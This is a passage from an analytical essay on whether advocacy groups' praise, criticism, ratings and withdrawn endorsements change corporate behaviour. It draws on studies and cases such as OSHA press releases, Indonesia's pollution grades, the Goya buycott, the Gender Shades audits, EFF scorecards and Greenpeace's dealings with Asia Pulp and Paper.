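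Silence has one advantage for the company's opponents, since repairs that nobody hears about don't improve the company's overall image. But if the company says nothing, its rivals don't learn that the repairs are affordable, regulators have less evidence that they could require such repairs, and outsiders have no public claim to check. The company also loses the 5 it would have gained from the publicity, and without that it might not make the repairs.

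### Wording and timing

The safest way to limit the halo is probably to give people facts about the conduct the advocate opposes. The wine experiment suggests that people rely less on a halo when they can judge something for themselves. Readers can use an estimate of the new oil fields' emissions to judge the fields, whereas "This is not an endorsement" gives them no information about the fields. Advocates should also put the criticism in the same sentence as the praise where possible, because the company will then find it harder to quote the praise alone.

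Words like "pioneering" and "compassionate" describe a company's character, which invites people to apply the praise to everything it does. A better letter to Whole Foods might have read: "Whole Foods is writing stricter standards for farm animals, and some of us are helping. We will report in 2008 on whether its suppliers follow them. Whatever the company does, we want the law to ban cages and crates." Groups that oppose eating meat could have stated that position too, though others might then have refused to sign. A joint letter tends to leave out whatever its signatories disagree about, which may be what the public needs to hear. Separate statements would avoid this problem.

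Praise for an industry-wide voluntary program is especially risky while a law is under discussion, because such programs strongly reduced support for regulation in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. An advocate can still confirm that a company has kept its promise, but should state support for the law first and save any warmer praise until after the vote.

Much of this advice is inferred from experiments on other questions, but an advocacy group could test it directly before publishing a statement. It could randomly assign people to read nothing about the methane repairs, praise alone, praise with a general disclaimer, or praise with specific facts about the new fields, then ask everyone whether officials should approve the drilling. With about 400 people per group, or 1,600 in total, the test would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between any two groups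 of one-fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider small.

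## Evidence that companies respond to praise, blame and ratings

Suppose an environmental group praises five oil companies that have begun to repair their methane leaks, and a year later those five leak less than their rivals. The praise may have encouraged them, but the group chose them because they were already making repairs, so they would probably have leaked less even without the praise.

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency started a program called 33/50. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, and offered public recognition to those that took part. Releases fell by half ahead of schedule, but the agency counted cuts from 1988, three years before the program began. In 1999 the economists Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon credited the program with significant cuts in the chemical industry. Martina Vidovic and Neha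 Khanna, who studied a wider range of large companies in 2007, attributed the fall to a trend the program had not caused.

Breitinger and Bonardi examined criticism of 451 multinationals between 2006 and 2009 and found that it fell most on large, visible companies that sell to the public or work in controversial industries such as tobacco and mining. Those companies may change for reasons unrelated to the criticism.

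Luck can make blame look effective and praise look harmful. Suppose every oil company leaks 1 percent of its gas in a lucky year and 3 percent in an unlucky one, and the two are equally likely. An advocacy group praises the companies at 1 percent and criticizes those at 3 percent. The next year, both sets will average 2 percent, so the criticized companies will seem to have cut their leaks by a third and the praised ones to have doubled theirs, even if no manager read what the group wrote.

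A convincing study therefore needs a comparison group of similar companies that nobody praised or blamed. Researchers have found good comparison groups for some ratings and some bad publicity, but rarely for praise.

### Bad grades and good grades

KLD Research and Analytics, a firm that rated companies for socially responsible investors, expanded its ratings to companies it had not previously covered. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used this expansion to study several hundred companies. Those that received poor environmental ratings went on to cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none, especially if they could do so cheaply.

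The expansion determined which companies KLD rated, but each company's rating depended on its own record. Heavy polluters also have more pollution to cut. The result is therefore good evidence that poor ratings matter, but it doesn't show that good ratings have no effect.

Ratings can also influence a company through its peers. In 2015 the sociologists Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley found that companies rated by KLD cut their emissions more when KLD rated more of their peers. Some companies that KLD had not rated cut their emissions too.

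Indonesia tried a simpler kind of rating. Its environmental agency had never imposed a fine and had lost 90 percent of its environmental and health cases in court, according to *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs* (García, Afsah and Sterner, 2008). In 1995 the agency turned to publicity, grading factories by color in a program called PROPER. Black factories had made almost no effort to control their pollution, and red ones had made some effort but still broke the legal limits. Blue factories met the limits, green ones polluted no more than half as much as the limits allowed, and gold was for international excellence.

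García and colleagues followed 145 factories from June 1995 to July 1997. Of the 95 initially graded black or red, 42 earned a better grade. Of the 50 initially graded blue or green, only 5 moved up and 15 moved down.

Bad grades seem to have prompted far more improvement than good ones, but the grading scale exaggerates the difference. A black factory could only keep its grade or improve. A red one could reach blue by obeying the law and reporting properly, while a blue one had to cut its pollution to half the legal limit to reach green. García and colleagues found that the incentive to improve seemed to fade after a factory's first steps. Further cuts may have cost more, a better grade may have been worth less to a factory that already had a decent one, or both. The agency awarded no gold grades in this period, so the effect of the highest grade could not be measured.

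García López, Sterner and Afsah (2009), in *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution*, tested PROPER as a whole by comparing participating factories with a control group. They estimated that the program reduced two standard measures of water pollution by about 32 percent, with the strongest response among factories that had poor records. They did not separate the effect of a good grade from that of a bad one. Some blue factories might have slipped further without a grade to protect.

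The agency told factories their first grades privately in June 1995 and warned them that it would publish new ones in December. By then, before the public had seen any grades, 27 of the 95 black and red factories had already improved. This suggests that the private grades, the warning, or both prompted them to act.

Managers may have feared the publicity, but they may also have used the information. *How Do Public Disclosure Pollution Control Programs Work?* (Blackman and colleagues, 2004) surveyed the factories and concluded that PROPER worked partly by telling managers about their own emissions and how to reduce them. An advocate with good measurements might therefore get some of the benefit by sending those measurements to the company before publishing anything.

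### Publicity about unsafe workplaces

The best evidence on blame comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. In 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. It did not make the cutoff public. A workplace with a penalty of $41,000 was probably much like one penalized $39,000, but it was more likely to end up in the local newspaper.

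In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this rule to measure how the publicity affected other workplaces. Johnson's 2017 draft reports that inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector as, and within 5 kilometers of, a company just above the cutoff than at those similarly close to a company just below it.

That figure understates the effect of a press release, because OSHA did not follow its rule strictly. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release, a 73 percent reduction from the average of 2.36 at workplaces near a company just under the cutoff.

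The improvement lasted for at least three years, the longest period Johnson examined. Serious accidents also became less common nearby. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, even when they were close by. Johnson also tried false cutoffs at other penalty levels and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the result is a coincidence.

The published article estimates that one press release is worth 210 inspections, while the draft put the figure at 40 or more. The draft counted only the workplaces within 5 kilometers that OSHA went on to inspect, and Johnson warned that its figure was probably a substantial underestimate. The estimate depends heavily on which workplaces one counts, but even 40 inspections is a lot for something as cheap as a press release.

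The companies that OSHA named also seemed to improve, but the evidence is only suggestive because Johnson had so few repeat inspections.

*Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, reports that publicity improved workplaces where unions were strong but not where they were weak. The likely reason is that unions helped workers use the bad news to make demands. If so, an advocate's report on methane leaks will do more where residents, staff or officials can act on it.

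OSHA also had advantages that most advocates lack. Its inspectors could enter workplaces, and its press releases may have reminded nearby managers that they could be inspected and fined too. OSHA didn't send newspapers similar releases about unusually safe workplaces, so we can't tell from its rule whether praise would have worked as well.

### What shoppers did

Shoppers have rewarded and punished the same company at the same time. In July 2020 Robert Unanue, chief executive of the Latin food company Goya, praised President Donald Trump at the White House. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters answered with a "buycott".

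*Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) found that Goya's sales rose by 22 percent, but the gain disappeared within three weeks. Sales rose by 56.4 percent in heavily Republican counties. The study found no strong boycott in heavily Democratic counties or among Latinos, Goya's core customers.

Press coverage suggested the opposite. Only 18 of more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline mentioned the buycott, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* (2023). The researchers used shopping records from 33,486 households and allowed for seasons, prices and the pandemic. In the two weeks after Unanue's remarks, 16.9 percent of the people who bought Goya products were first-time buyers.

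More people could join the buycott than the boycott, because only 7 percent of American households bought Goya regularly and could therefore stop, while anyone could buy its products. But most of the new customers didn't come back. SciTechDaily reports that a modest boycott effect in heavily Democratic counties lasted up to eight weeks, longer than the buycott. Some of the extra sales may have come from shoppers who had simply heard the name Goya more often that month.

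One company's experience can't show whether rewards or punishments are larger. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2024) studied more than 100 occasions when companies took positions on divisive issues such as racial justice and reproductive rights. They used records from a payment card network that covers about 20 percent of American consumer spending. They estimated what each company would otherwise have sold from its own past sales and those of thousands of other companies. They also used people's donations to infer who was likely to agree with each position.

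The Becker Friedman Institute's *Consuming Values* (2026), which summarizes the latest version of the study, reports that people who agreed with a company spent about 19 percent more there in the following month, while those who disagreed spent about 12 percent less. Both effects faded but were still detectable a year later. Total revenue rose by about 3 percent in the first month. In the 2024 draft, changes in total revenue after the first month were too small to distinguish from zero.

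Under these figures, a company whose customers all held strong views would gain sales if more than 39 percent of them agreed with it and lose sales if fewer did, since 39 percent of 19 roughly equals 61 percent of 12. This may help explain why earlier studies disagree. Conway and Boxell cite one in which Walmart's stand for stricter gun control reduced visits to its stores.

The estimates are for a position that a quarter of consumers had heard about, which would make it the fourth best known in the data. Conway and Boxell assume that the effect is proportional to awareness. If only 5 percent of customers heard about a decision, the 3 percent gain in revenue would therefore shrink to 0.6 percent. Few people follow news about methane repairs, so an oil company should expect the repairs to bring in little extra business, even if an environmental group praises them.

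These shoppers were also responding to the company's actions rather than to an advocate's comments, so the results show that customers can reward a company, but not how much an advocacy group's praise would add.

### What investors reward

Researchers can compare the effects of good and bad news more directly by measuring share prices around each announcement, as King did for boycotts.

*Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth* (Krüger, 2015) measured how share prices reacted to 2,116 events that affected communities, workers, customers or the environment. Prices fell clearly after bad news, typically costing shareholders about $76 million, and fell slightly after good news. *Every Little Helps?* (Capelle-Blancard and Petit, 2019) examined about 33,000 news items on 100 companies and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.1 percent after bad news and did not rise after good news.

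Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, found that from 1980 to 2009, companies' stock prices rose after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had done something good for the environment and fell after it reported something harmful. Over those three decades, the gains shrank and the losses grew. Flammer attributes this to investors coming to expect good environmental behavior, so that it impressed them less and its absence troubled them more.

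More recent findings are mixed. Pyzhov, Glover and Alexeev (2024), in *Public Perception, Identification, and Market Impact of ESG events*, found that good and bad news both moved prices, with bad news moving them more, but that environmental news had little effect. The asset manager Mirova describes a study of news from 2010 to 2018 in which good news had the larger effect. When at least five articles covered a story that mattered to the company's finances, prices rose about 2.18 percent after good news and fell about 0.70 percent after bad news.

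That difference makes sense if investors care mainly about profit. A methane program benefits shareholders only if the gas it saves is worth more than the program costs. When a share price falls after news of a good deed, investors may therefore be reacting to the cost of the deed rather than to the praise.

Investors' reactions also depend on the company's record. Krüger found that investors responded better to good news from companies with known controversies than from other companies. Flammer found that good environmental news raised share prices less at companies with strong environmental records, and that bad news hurt those companies less. Both results fit the theory that each gain in reputation is worth less than the one before. Praise may therefore be worth most to the companies that advocates least want to help, which is a difficulty for opponents of the oil company.

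Capelle-Blancard and Petit found that share prices responded to media coverage but not to disclosures by advocacy groups or companies' press releases. A group that wants its praise or criticism to affect the share price probably needs a newspaper to report it.

A 1997 study by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, cited by García and colleagues, found that after the American government published companies' toxic releases, those whose share prices fell further also made larger cuts in their emissions. The companies with the biggest falls may have had the easiest cuts to make, but the study measured changes in emissions as well as investors' reactions.

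### Face-analysis companies after Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately three companies' software guessed gender from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They named the companies: Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++. The products misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

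In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported a second test, from August 2018. They added Amazon and Kairos to the companies in the first audit. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | 2017 test | August 2018 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
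| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and their largest improvements were for the group the audit had shown they served worst, so the audit probably contributed. But Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, so they could tell that those companies were still behind but not whether they had also improved. With only five companies, the difference between those named and those not named could also reflect how much each was already investing in its product.

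Naming three companies may have put pressure on their rivals, but Amazon and Kairos had still not reached the named companies' level by August 2018. By contrast, safety improved at workplaces near those that OSHA named, though an unsafe workplace may be quicker to fix than a trained model.

The audits tested older AI systems, and their error rates do not show how accurate current ones are. The debate also moved from whether the software worked equally well to whether companies should sell it. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that guessed a person's gender, age and emotions.

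The audits helped make facial recognition a public issue, but their share of the credit for those decisions can't be separated from that of the protests and years of work by civil rights groups. An advocate who opposed the technology altogether might also have worried in 2018 that more accurate software would be easier to sell. Raji and colleagues later cautioned in *Saving Face* (2020) that an audit can lead a company to fix only the task and the groups that the audit covers.

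### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's stars

In 2011 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, began publishing *Who Has Your Back*, a *scorecard* that rated technology and telecommunications companies against stated criteria. Companies earned stars for practices such as telling users when the government asked for their data and publishing how many requests they received. Each star was praise for a single practice, so a company could earn one and miss another.

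Many companies adopted the practices that EFF rewarded. Google published its first report on government requests in 2010, before the scorecard existed. Twitter followed in 2012 and Microsoft in March 2013. Facebook, Yahoo and Apple published theirs later in 2013, and Verizon and AT&T in early 2014.

The timing makes it hard to credit EFF's star ratings for companies' improved policies. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the American government was collecting data from major technology companies. Those companies then had a strong reason to show customers that they were not handing over data freely. Shareholders at Verizon and AT&T also proposed that the companies publish reports on government requests for data. EFF itself said in 2014 that the Snowden leaks appeared to have prompted dozens of companies to improve their policies.

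The scorecard may still have influenced how companies tried to look trustworthy, because EFF's criteria gave them a short list of things to do. EFF also contacted companies before publication, giving them a chance to change a policy and earn a star. A change made in the weeks between EFF pointing out a gap and publishing the scorecard would be better evidence of its influence than a rise in the number of stars from one year to the next.

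But companies could also ignore the ratings. EFF gave the messaging service WhatsApp a year's notice before rating it in 2015, and WhatsApp still adopted none of the practices that EFF recommended. It earned its only star because its parent company, Facebook, had publicly opposed government-mandated back doors into encrypted products.

To separate EFF's influence from Snowden's, researchers would need similar companies that faced the same public anger but weren't on EFF's scorecard. Such companies are hard to find because EFF chose to rate the companies with the most data about the most people.

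### Praise and blame compared

Investors usually respond more to bad news than to good, but shoppers don't. In Conway and Boxell's data, the reward from people who agreed with a company was larger than the punishment from those who disagreed. Advocates should therefore consider who would respond to their praise before assuming it will have less effect than blame. A company that depends on sympathetic customers may value praise more than one that sells mainly to other businesses.

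How long an effect lasts seems to depend less on whether it began with praise or blame than on what people have to do to sustain it. A factory that installs a guardrail after a press release will probably still have it three years later, while a shopper who buys Goya beans to make a point has to buy them again on the next trip. If praise leads a company to replace leaking equipment, the effect could last as long as the new equipment.

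There is better evidence that companies respond to blame of other companies than to praise of them. The safety improvements near OSHA's targets fit the model by Mackey and colleagues, in which threats motivate more companies than rewards do. Sharkey and Bromley's results suggest that ratings can also influence unrated companies, but don't separate the effects of good and bad ratings.

Both praise and blame can draw effort away from things that outsiders don't measure. Most of the studies above tracked only the conduct that someone was rating or publicizing, so they would have missed this shift. In a 2012 article, the economist Susan Lu found that after the government began publishing quality scores for American nursing homes in 2002, the homes improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. An advocacy group that rewards methane repairs should therefore also check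 something it hasn't told the company it is watching, such as spills.

The clearest test of praise alone was on individuals rather than companies. The economist Jana Gallus gave purely symbolic awards to randomly chosen new volunteer editors of the German-language Wikipedia. In a 2017 article, Gallus reported that the awards raised the share who stayed active in the next month by about 20 percent, and that some of the effect lasted for a year. Managers may enjoy recognition too, but they also have to stay within budgets and answer to shareholders, so a company may respond much less than a volunteer.

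Advocates could run a similar test on companies. A group that finds 60 companies worthy of credit could praise them publicly in random order over two years and compare those already praised with those still waiting. Every company would eventually get the credit it had earned, and the random order would keep the group from starting with the companies that were already improving fastest.

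## Withdrawing praise, and dividing roles among groups

After an oil company has repaired its methane leaks and an environmental group has praised it, the wells still need to be inspected for new leaks. Suppose the inspections cost the company 2 a year and the praise is worth 3 a year. If the group will never withdraw the praise, the company can stop inspecting, save the 2 and keep the 3. The praise may have helped bring about the repairs, but it gives the company no reason to keep the wells sealed.

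Now suppose the group has a 50 percent chance of noticing a year without inspections, and withdraws its praise for one year if it notices. The company saves 2 by skipping the inspections and loses 1.5 on average, so it still gains. If the group withholds its praise for two years, the expected loss rises to 3 and the company keeps inspecting. A group with only a 25 percent chance of noticing would have to withhold praise for three years.

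False alarms weaken the incentive to inspect. If the group wrongly withdraws its praise from one in five companies that did inspect, inspecting only lowers a company's chance of losing two years of praise from 50 to 20 percent. That reduction is worth 1.8, less than the inspections cost.

### What makes withdrawal credible

The company also has to believe that the group would withdraw its praise. A group that does so admits to a misjudgment, and may lose both its access to managers and a project that its staff spent years on. A company that knows this may expect the group to overlook a lapse.

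The group can make a lapse harder to overlook by attaching a specific condition to its praise, such as a leak rate below 0.5 percent. Any later argument is then about the measurement. Setting a review date also helps, because the group has to say something that day and nobody on its staff has to decide when to start a quarrel. The measurements should come from someone whose income doesn't depend on the result.

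The group should also tell the company in advance how it will respond to a lapse. For example, it might give the company 60 days to fix the problem, then publish a correction, then restart its campaign. If the group's only option is to end the relationship, it will hesitate to act on a modest breach. The group should also explain how the company can earn the praise back, because a company that has lost it forever has nothing more to gain from the group by fixing the problem.

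### Greenpeace and Asia Pulp and Paper

On February 5, 2013, Asia Pulp and Paper (APP), one of the world's largest paper producers, promised that it and its suppliers would stop clearing Indonesia's natural forests. By then, Greenpeace had persuaded more than 100 companies to act, many by suspending contracts with APP. One was the toymaker Mattel, which had packed Barbie dolls in boxes made with APP's paper.

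Greenpeace suspended its campaign and cautiously praised the decision. In Greenpeace's *Major Breakthrough in Protection for Indonesia's Remaining Rainforests* (2013), the head of its Indonesian forest campaign commended APP for the commitment but added that "it's what happens in the forest that counts". The same day, Greenpeace wrote to APRIL, APP's main Indonesian rival, to ask when it would make a similar promise. But the announcement set no review date and named no penalty for a breach.

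Other groups kept pressing APP. WWF-Indonesia's *Advisory to Buyers and Investors of the Sinar Mas Group* (2013) welcomed APP's deadline for ending its use of natural forest wood, but told companies not to buy from APP until independent groups had verified the results. Its reasons for doubt were that APP's own team had classified a fairly intact forest as "scrub" and let a supplier clear it, and that outside groups had found violations before APP's monitoring did.

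Not all customers waited to buy from APP again. According to *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, the office supplies chain Staples resumed buying and agreed to work with Greenpeace on monitoring the pledge, while the Rainforest Action Network protested at Staples stores. Two years after the pledge, Rainforest Alliance's *Moderate progress made, more work to do*, an evaluation that APP had requested, rated the company's overall progress as moderate. The Rainforest Action Network rejected that verdict because hundreds of land conflicts and significant forest loss continued.

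Greenpeace ended the relationship in May 2018. Wright (2018) reports in the Associated Press article *Greenpeace* that the news agency had found extensive links between APP's parent, the Sinar Mas Group, and nearly all of the 27 wood suppliers that the group had called independent. Greenpeace then investigated and found that two companies connected to Sinar Mas had cleared almost 8,000 hectares since 2013. Two employees of an APP sister company owned one, and Sinar Mas's coal-mining arm owned the other.

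That clearing was small compared with the more than half a million hectares of forest that Greenpeace credited the partnership with conserving. In *This company promised to stop deforestation but we caught them out*, Greenpeace adviser Grant Rosoman explained the break, giving as much weight to the concealment as to the clearing. Greenpeace had shown its evidence to the company's leaders, and they had refused to disclose what they owned. Rosoman cited the principle of "no permanent enemies, no permanent friends".

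Eco-Business' *Greenpeace breaks up with APP after investigation links paper firm to deforestation* quotes APP's reply that Greenpeace had "expanded the issue to the rest of the Sinar Mas Group", which the forest policy did not cover. Greenpeace had praised a promise by APP, and later judged APP by the conduct of its owners' other businesses. That was reasonable if the owners could move the clearing from one company to another, but Greenpeace would have been in a stronger position if it had said in 2013 that it would do so. Rosoman acknowledged that Greenpeace had always suspected such links. Greenpeace had obtained a public list of APP's suppliers, and it could also have demanded to know who owned them.

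Monitoring was the other weakness. The 2013 terms gave the job to The Forest Trust, with observers from advocacy groups, but Rosoman described the Trust as APP's consultants. After Greenpeace left, the Trust stayed with APP. Greenpeace's checks before the agreement had also missed the ownership links. Wright reports that some activists thought the owners had used the truce to shield themselves while they built a huge new mill in Sumatra.

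The break freed Greenpeace to campaign again, but there is little sign that it made APP keep its commitments. Mongabay's *Report alleges APP continues deforestation 10 years after pledge to stop* (2023) describes a Greenpeace review that found 75,000 hectares of deforestation between 2013 and 2022 in the concessions of APP's suppliers and connected companies. APP denied that any of its suppliers had cleared natural forest since 2013, but acknowledged moving a cutoff date for new suppliers from 2013 to 2020, which would let it accept companies that had cleared forest in between.

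The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood and paper, cut ties with APP in 2007 and has set firmer conditions for restoring them. Under a May 2024 agreement, APP must repair past harm, and FSC's *Asia Pulp and Paper (APP)* states that APP's companies can become eligible for certification only after the repairs are complete and verified. FSC suspended the process in January 2025 over questions about who owned another paper company, and resumed it that July. Greenpeace and other groups called the resumption "a massive greenwash", according to Eco-Business' *Forest Stewardship Council lifts suspension of Asia Pulp & Paper*. WWF-Indonesia, which had told buyers to stay away in 2013, now works with APP and welcomes the process in its *Advisory to Buyers and Investors of APP Group*, so Greenpeace and WWF-Indonesia have roughly exchanged roles.

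A certifier in Singapore has since shown how to withdraw approval in steps. In October 2026, after fires in Indonesia spread haze across the region, the Singapore Environment Council restricted APP's green label because authorities had linked three of its wood suppliers to the fires. AsiaOne's *Singapore haze* (2026) reports that APP must now send daily reports on how it is fighting fires on those suppliers' land. If the reports don't show effective action, the council may suspend the certificate. Large supermarkets have previously pulled products that lost the label, so APP still has a reason to act quickly. The restriction has no end date, as CNA's *Indonesian firm APP says green label restrictions are not a suspension* (2026) noted.

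### Points off for a broken promise

A scorecard makes withdrawing praise routine, because its publisher has to reconsider every score in each new edition. Greenpeace's *Guide to Greener Electronics* rated the makers of computers, phones and televisions, and Greenpeace could deduct points from a company it caught lying, applying double standards or lobbying against environmental rules.

Hewlett-Packard (HP), Dell and Lenovo had all promised to remove two kinds of hazardous material, PVC plastic and brominated flame retardants, from their products by the end of 2009. Scoop's *Greener Electronics* (2009) reported that by July 2009 each had a penalty point for backtracking. Greenpeace penalized the companies before the deadline, while they could still change course. HP fell three places to 16th in Greenpeace's ranking, according to CRN's *Greenpeace Says HP, Dell, Lenovo Backtrack On Promises*.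 Dell told CRN that its commitment was genuine but that it had adjusted its timetable because many components had no viable alternative.

Dell may have been right about some components, but HP's success made the excuse harder to accept. By October 2010 HP was selling several lines of notebooks and desktops without the two materials, while Dell and Lenovo had no complete line without them, according to a Greenpeace release published by Common Dreams (2010). In the same edition Greenpeace gave Microsoft its first penalty point and Toshiba its second, for misleading customers about its commitments.

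HP reached first place in Greenpeace's guide in November 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hewlett-Packard tops Greenpeace Guide to Greener Electronics* (2011). The earlier penalty had not prevented HP from earning praise later, which gave other penalized companies a reason to improve. But the 2011 guide also scored energy use and the sustainability of a company's operations, so HP's rise does not show how well it kept its promise about chemicals. By 2017, HP, Dell, Lenovo and five other brands had still not fully kept their promises, according to Trellis' *Why consumer electronics giants are flunking toxic phaseouts*.

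Penalizing companies for broken promises also has the side effect of favoring those that make no promises. Greenpeace partly offset this by awarding points for good policies as well as good practice, so a company that stayed silent missed out on the policy points.

### Apple and the Electronic Frontier Foundation

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has alternated between praising and attacking Apple, with no formal agreement to suspend or end. In February 2016, a federal court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock the work iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused because it would have had to write software to defeat its own security, and EFF supported Apple in court.

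EFF still criticized Apple's other choices. Apple held the keys to most of its customers' iCloud backups, so it could open them for investigators. In 2019 EFF started a campaign called Fix It Already, asking Apple to let users encrypt their backups with keys the company did not hold.

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. EFF called the plan a backdoor, collected signatures against it and flew a banner over Apple's headquarters. Apple postponed the plan in September and dropped it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for backups. Apple cannot read backups encrypted this way. EFF declared victory and applauded the company. Many security researchers and other rights groups had made the same demands, so EFF can claim only part of the credit.

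Apple withdrew the new encryption option from British customers in February 2025, after the British government reportedly issued a secret order requiring it to provide access to encrypted data. EFF regretted the loss but aimed most of its criticism at the government. In January 2026, EFF began another campaign, Encrypt It Already, which pressed Apple and Google to deliver the encrypted messaging between iPhones and Android phones that they had promised.

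EFF set no review dates for Apple, but its position on encryption has been public and steady for years, so Apple could predict which decisions EFF would praise and which it would protest. EFF also had nothing to retract in 2021, because it had backed Apple's stand against a court order but never vouched for the company. Its task was easier than Greenpeace's in one respect, because Apple announced its plan to scan photos, while Sinar Mas hid its links to the companies clearing forests.

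### Tomatoes and an automatic penalty

The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a Florida farmworkers' organization, has written withdrawal into contracts. It boycotted Taco Bell from 2001 until 2005, when the chain's owner agreed to pay a penny more per pound of tomatoes to raise workers' wages. Similar agreements with other companies led to the Fair Food Program, which by 2011 covered about 90 percent of Florida's tomato production.

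Buyers such as McDonald's, Walmart and Whole Foods sign legally binding agreements to pay the premium and to stop buying from any grower that the program suspends. A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, audits the farms and answers a 24-hour complaint line. A grower can correct most violations and stay in the program. A grower that refuses, or one where the council finds an abuse as serious as forced labor, loses its sales to all participating buyers.

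This solves the problem of hesitant advocates, because the coalition doesn't have to decide each time whether a breach is worth a fight. It also doesn't have to persuade shoppers to care. Farm workers can report what an auditor would miss on a one-day visit. The coalition can credit Walmart for how it buys tomatoes without vouching for the wages in its stores.

A suspension can take work away from the people it is meant to protect, so it does the most good as a threat that the council rarely has to carry out. The design also depends on enough buyers signing, and the coalition has had to keep campaigning against companies that refuse, such as Wendy's, which it began boycotting in 2016. Few advocates have that much control over a company's sales. An environmental group could gain more control by persuading several large buyers of natural gas to put a maximum leak rate in their contracts.

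### When a harsher group helps

The coalition both gives rewards and organizes boycotts, but many movements divide those jobs among groups. The *radical flank effect* is the help or harm that a more confrontational group brings to more moderate groups in the same cause. The confrontational group can make the moderates look reasonable or give a company a reason to settle with them, but it can also lead the public or officials to see the whole movement as extreme.

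When companies bid for a cooperative group's approval, a stronger threat from a confrontational group raises their offers. The cooperative group might therefore gain by helping to fund the threat, and *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* tested in an online game whether people would do so. The first $10 that the cooperative group gave raised the harm the confrontational group could threaten from $30 to $45. According to the model, that would raise the companies' offers by $15, so even a player who cared only about the cooperative group's own results should have given the $10.

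But 52 of the 161 people playing the cooperative group, or 32 percent, gave nothing. The researchers thought these players did not realize how much they depended on the other group. The players had not been told in the instructions that a donation would raise the offers they received, so many of them may not have known this.

Rivalry may also explain some of the result. Among players who said they cared only about what their own group achieved, 60 percent gave nothing, compared with 12 percent of those who cared about what both groups achieved. Real advocacy groups are rivals for donors and credit. Funders can get around this by supporting both kinds of group. In 2013 the Tides Foundation gave $97,000 to the Rainforest Action Network and more than $100,000 each to Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund.

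Evidence from real disputes shows that a radical flank can help or hurt. Grandy and Hiatt (2024), in *The Radical Flank Revisited*, studied 778 applications for licenses to run American hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019. They counted formal objections as moderate tactics and protests as radical ones, and measured how long each license took, which averaged 1,695 days.

The effect of combining protests with formal objections depended on how much discretion state regulators had. Projects that faced both took about 1,526 days (90 percent) longer to get a license where regulators had a lot of discretion, but got one about 560 days (33 percent) sooner where regulators had little. Across all states, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

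Grandy and Hiatt attribute the difference to who takes the blame. Regulators who are free to decide have to defend their decisions, so a protest threatens their reputation, and they can relieve the pressure by meeting the moderates' demands. Regulators with little freedom can shift the blame to the legislators who wrote the rules. Those legislators can then dismiss the entire movement as extreme, because protesters are usually a small part of the electorate.

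The explanation is plausible, but protesters may also choose the most damaging projects, which would take longer to license anyway. This would not explain why the combination sped up licenses elsewhere, though that finding rests on few cases. Only 12 percent of all the licenses faced both tactics. If the share was similar where discretion was low, about 22 of the 187 applications there faced both. The study also measured delay, and regulators eventually approved most of the plants.

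Experiments on public opinion also give mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) gave people invented news stories about environmental protests in which some groups were peaceful and others used violence or sabotage. In a study of 485 people about a dispute over sustainable food at a British university, the presence of a violent group raised support for the peaceful one. In a study of 455 people about protests against fracking in the United States, it mainly lowered support for the violent group. Both effects came from changes in how much people identified with the groups. Most corporate campaigns use far milder tactics, so a boycott or a rude banner may create less contrast between groups.

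An advocate planning to divide roles should therefore ask who will make the decision and whether that person can grant what the moderates want. A chief executive who can order methane repairs is more like a regulator with discretion, whereas a plant manager who needs approval from headquarters can blame superiors for a refusal.

### The risk of being won over

Companies can exploit the division between groups. In 1991 Ronald Duchin, a partner in the public relations firm Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin, advised American cattle producers on how to deal with activists, as John Stauber and Sheldon Rampton describe in *Toxic Sludge Is Good for You*. Duchin sorted activists into radicals, opportunists, idealists and realists. He advised isolating the radicals, teaching the idealists to become realists, and then persuading the realists to agree with the industry. He thought opportunists, who wanted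 visibility and influence, would settle for the appearance of a partial victory. He expected that radicals would soon look self-serving without the support of idealists and realists.

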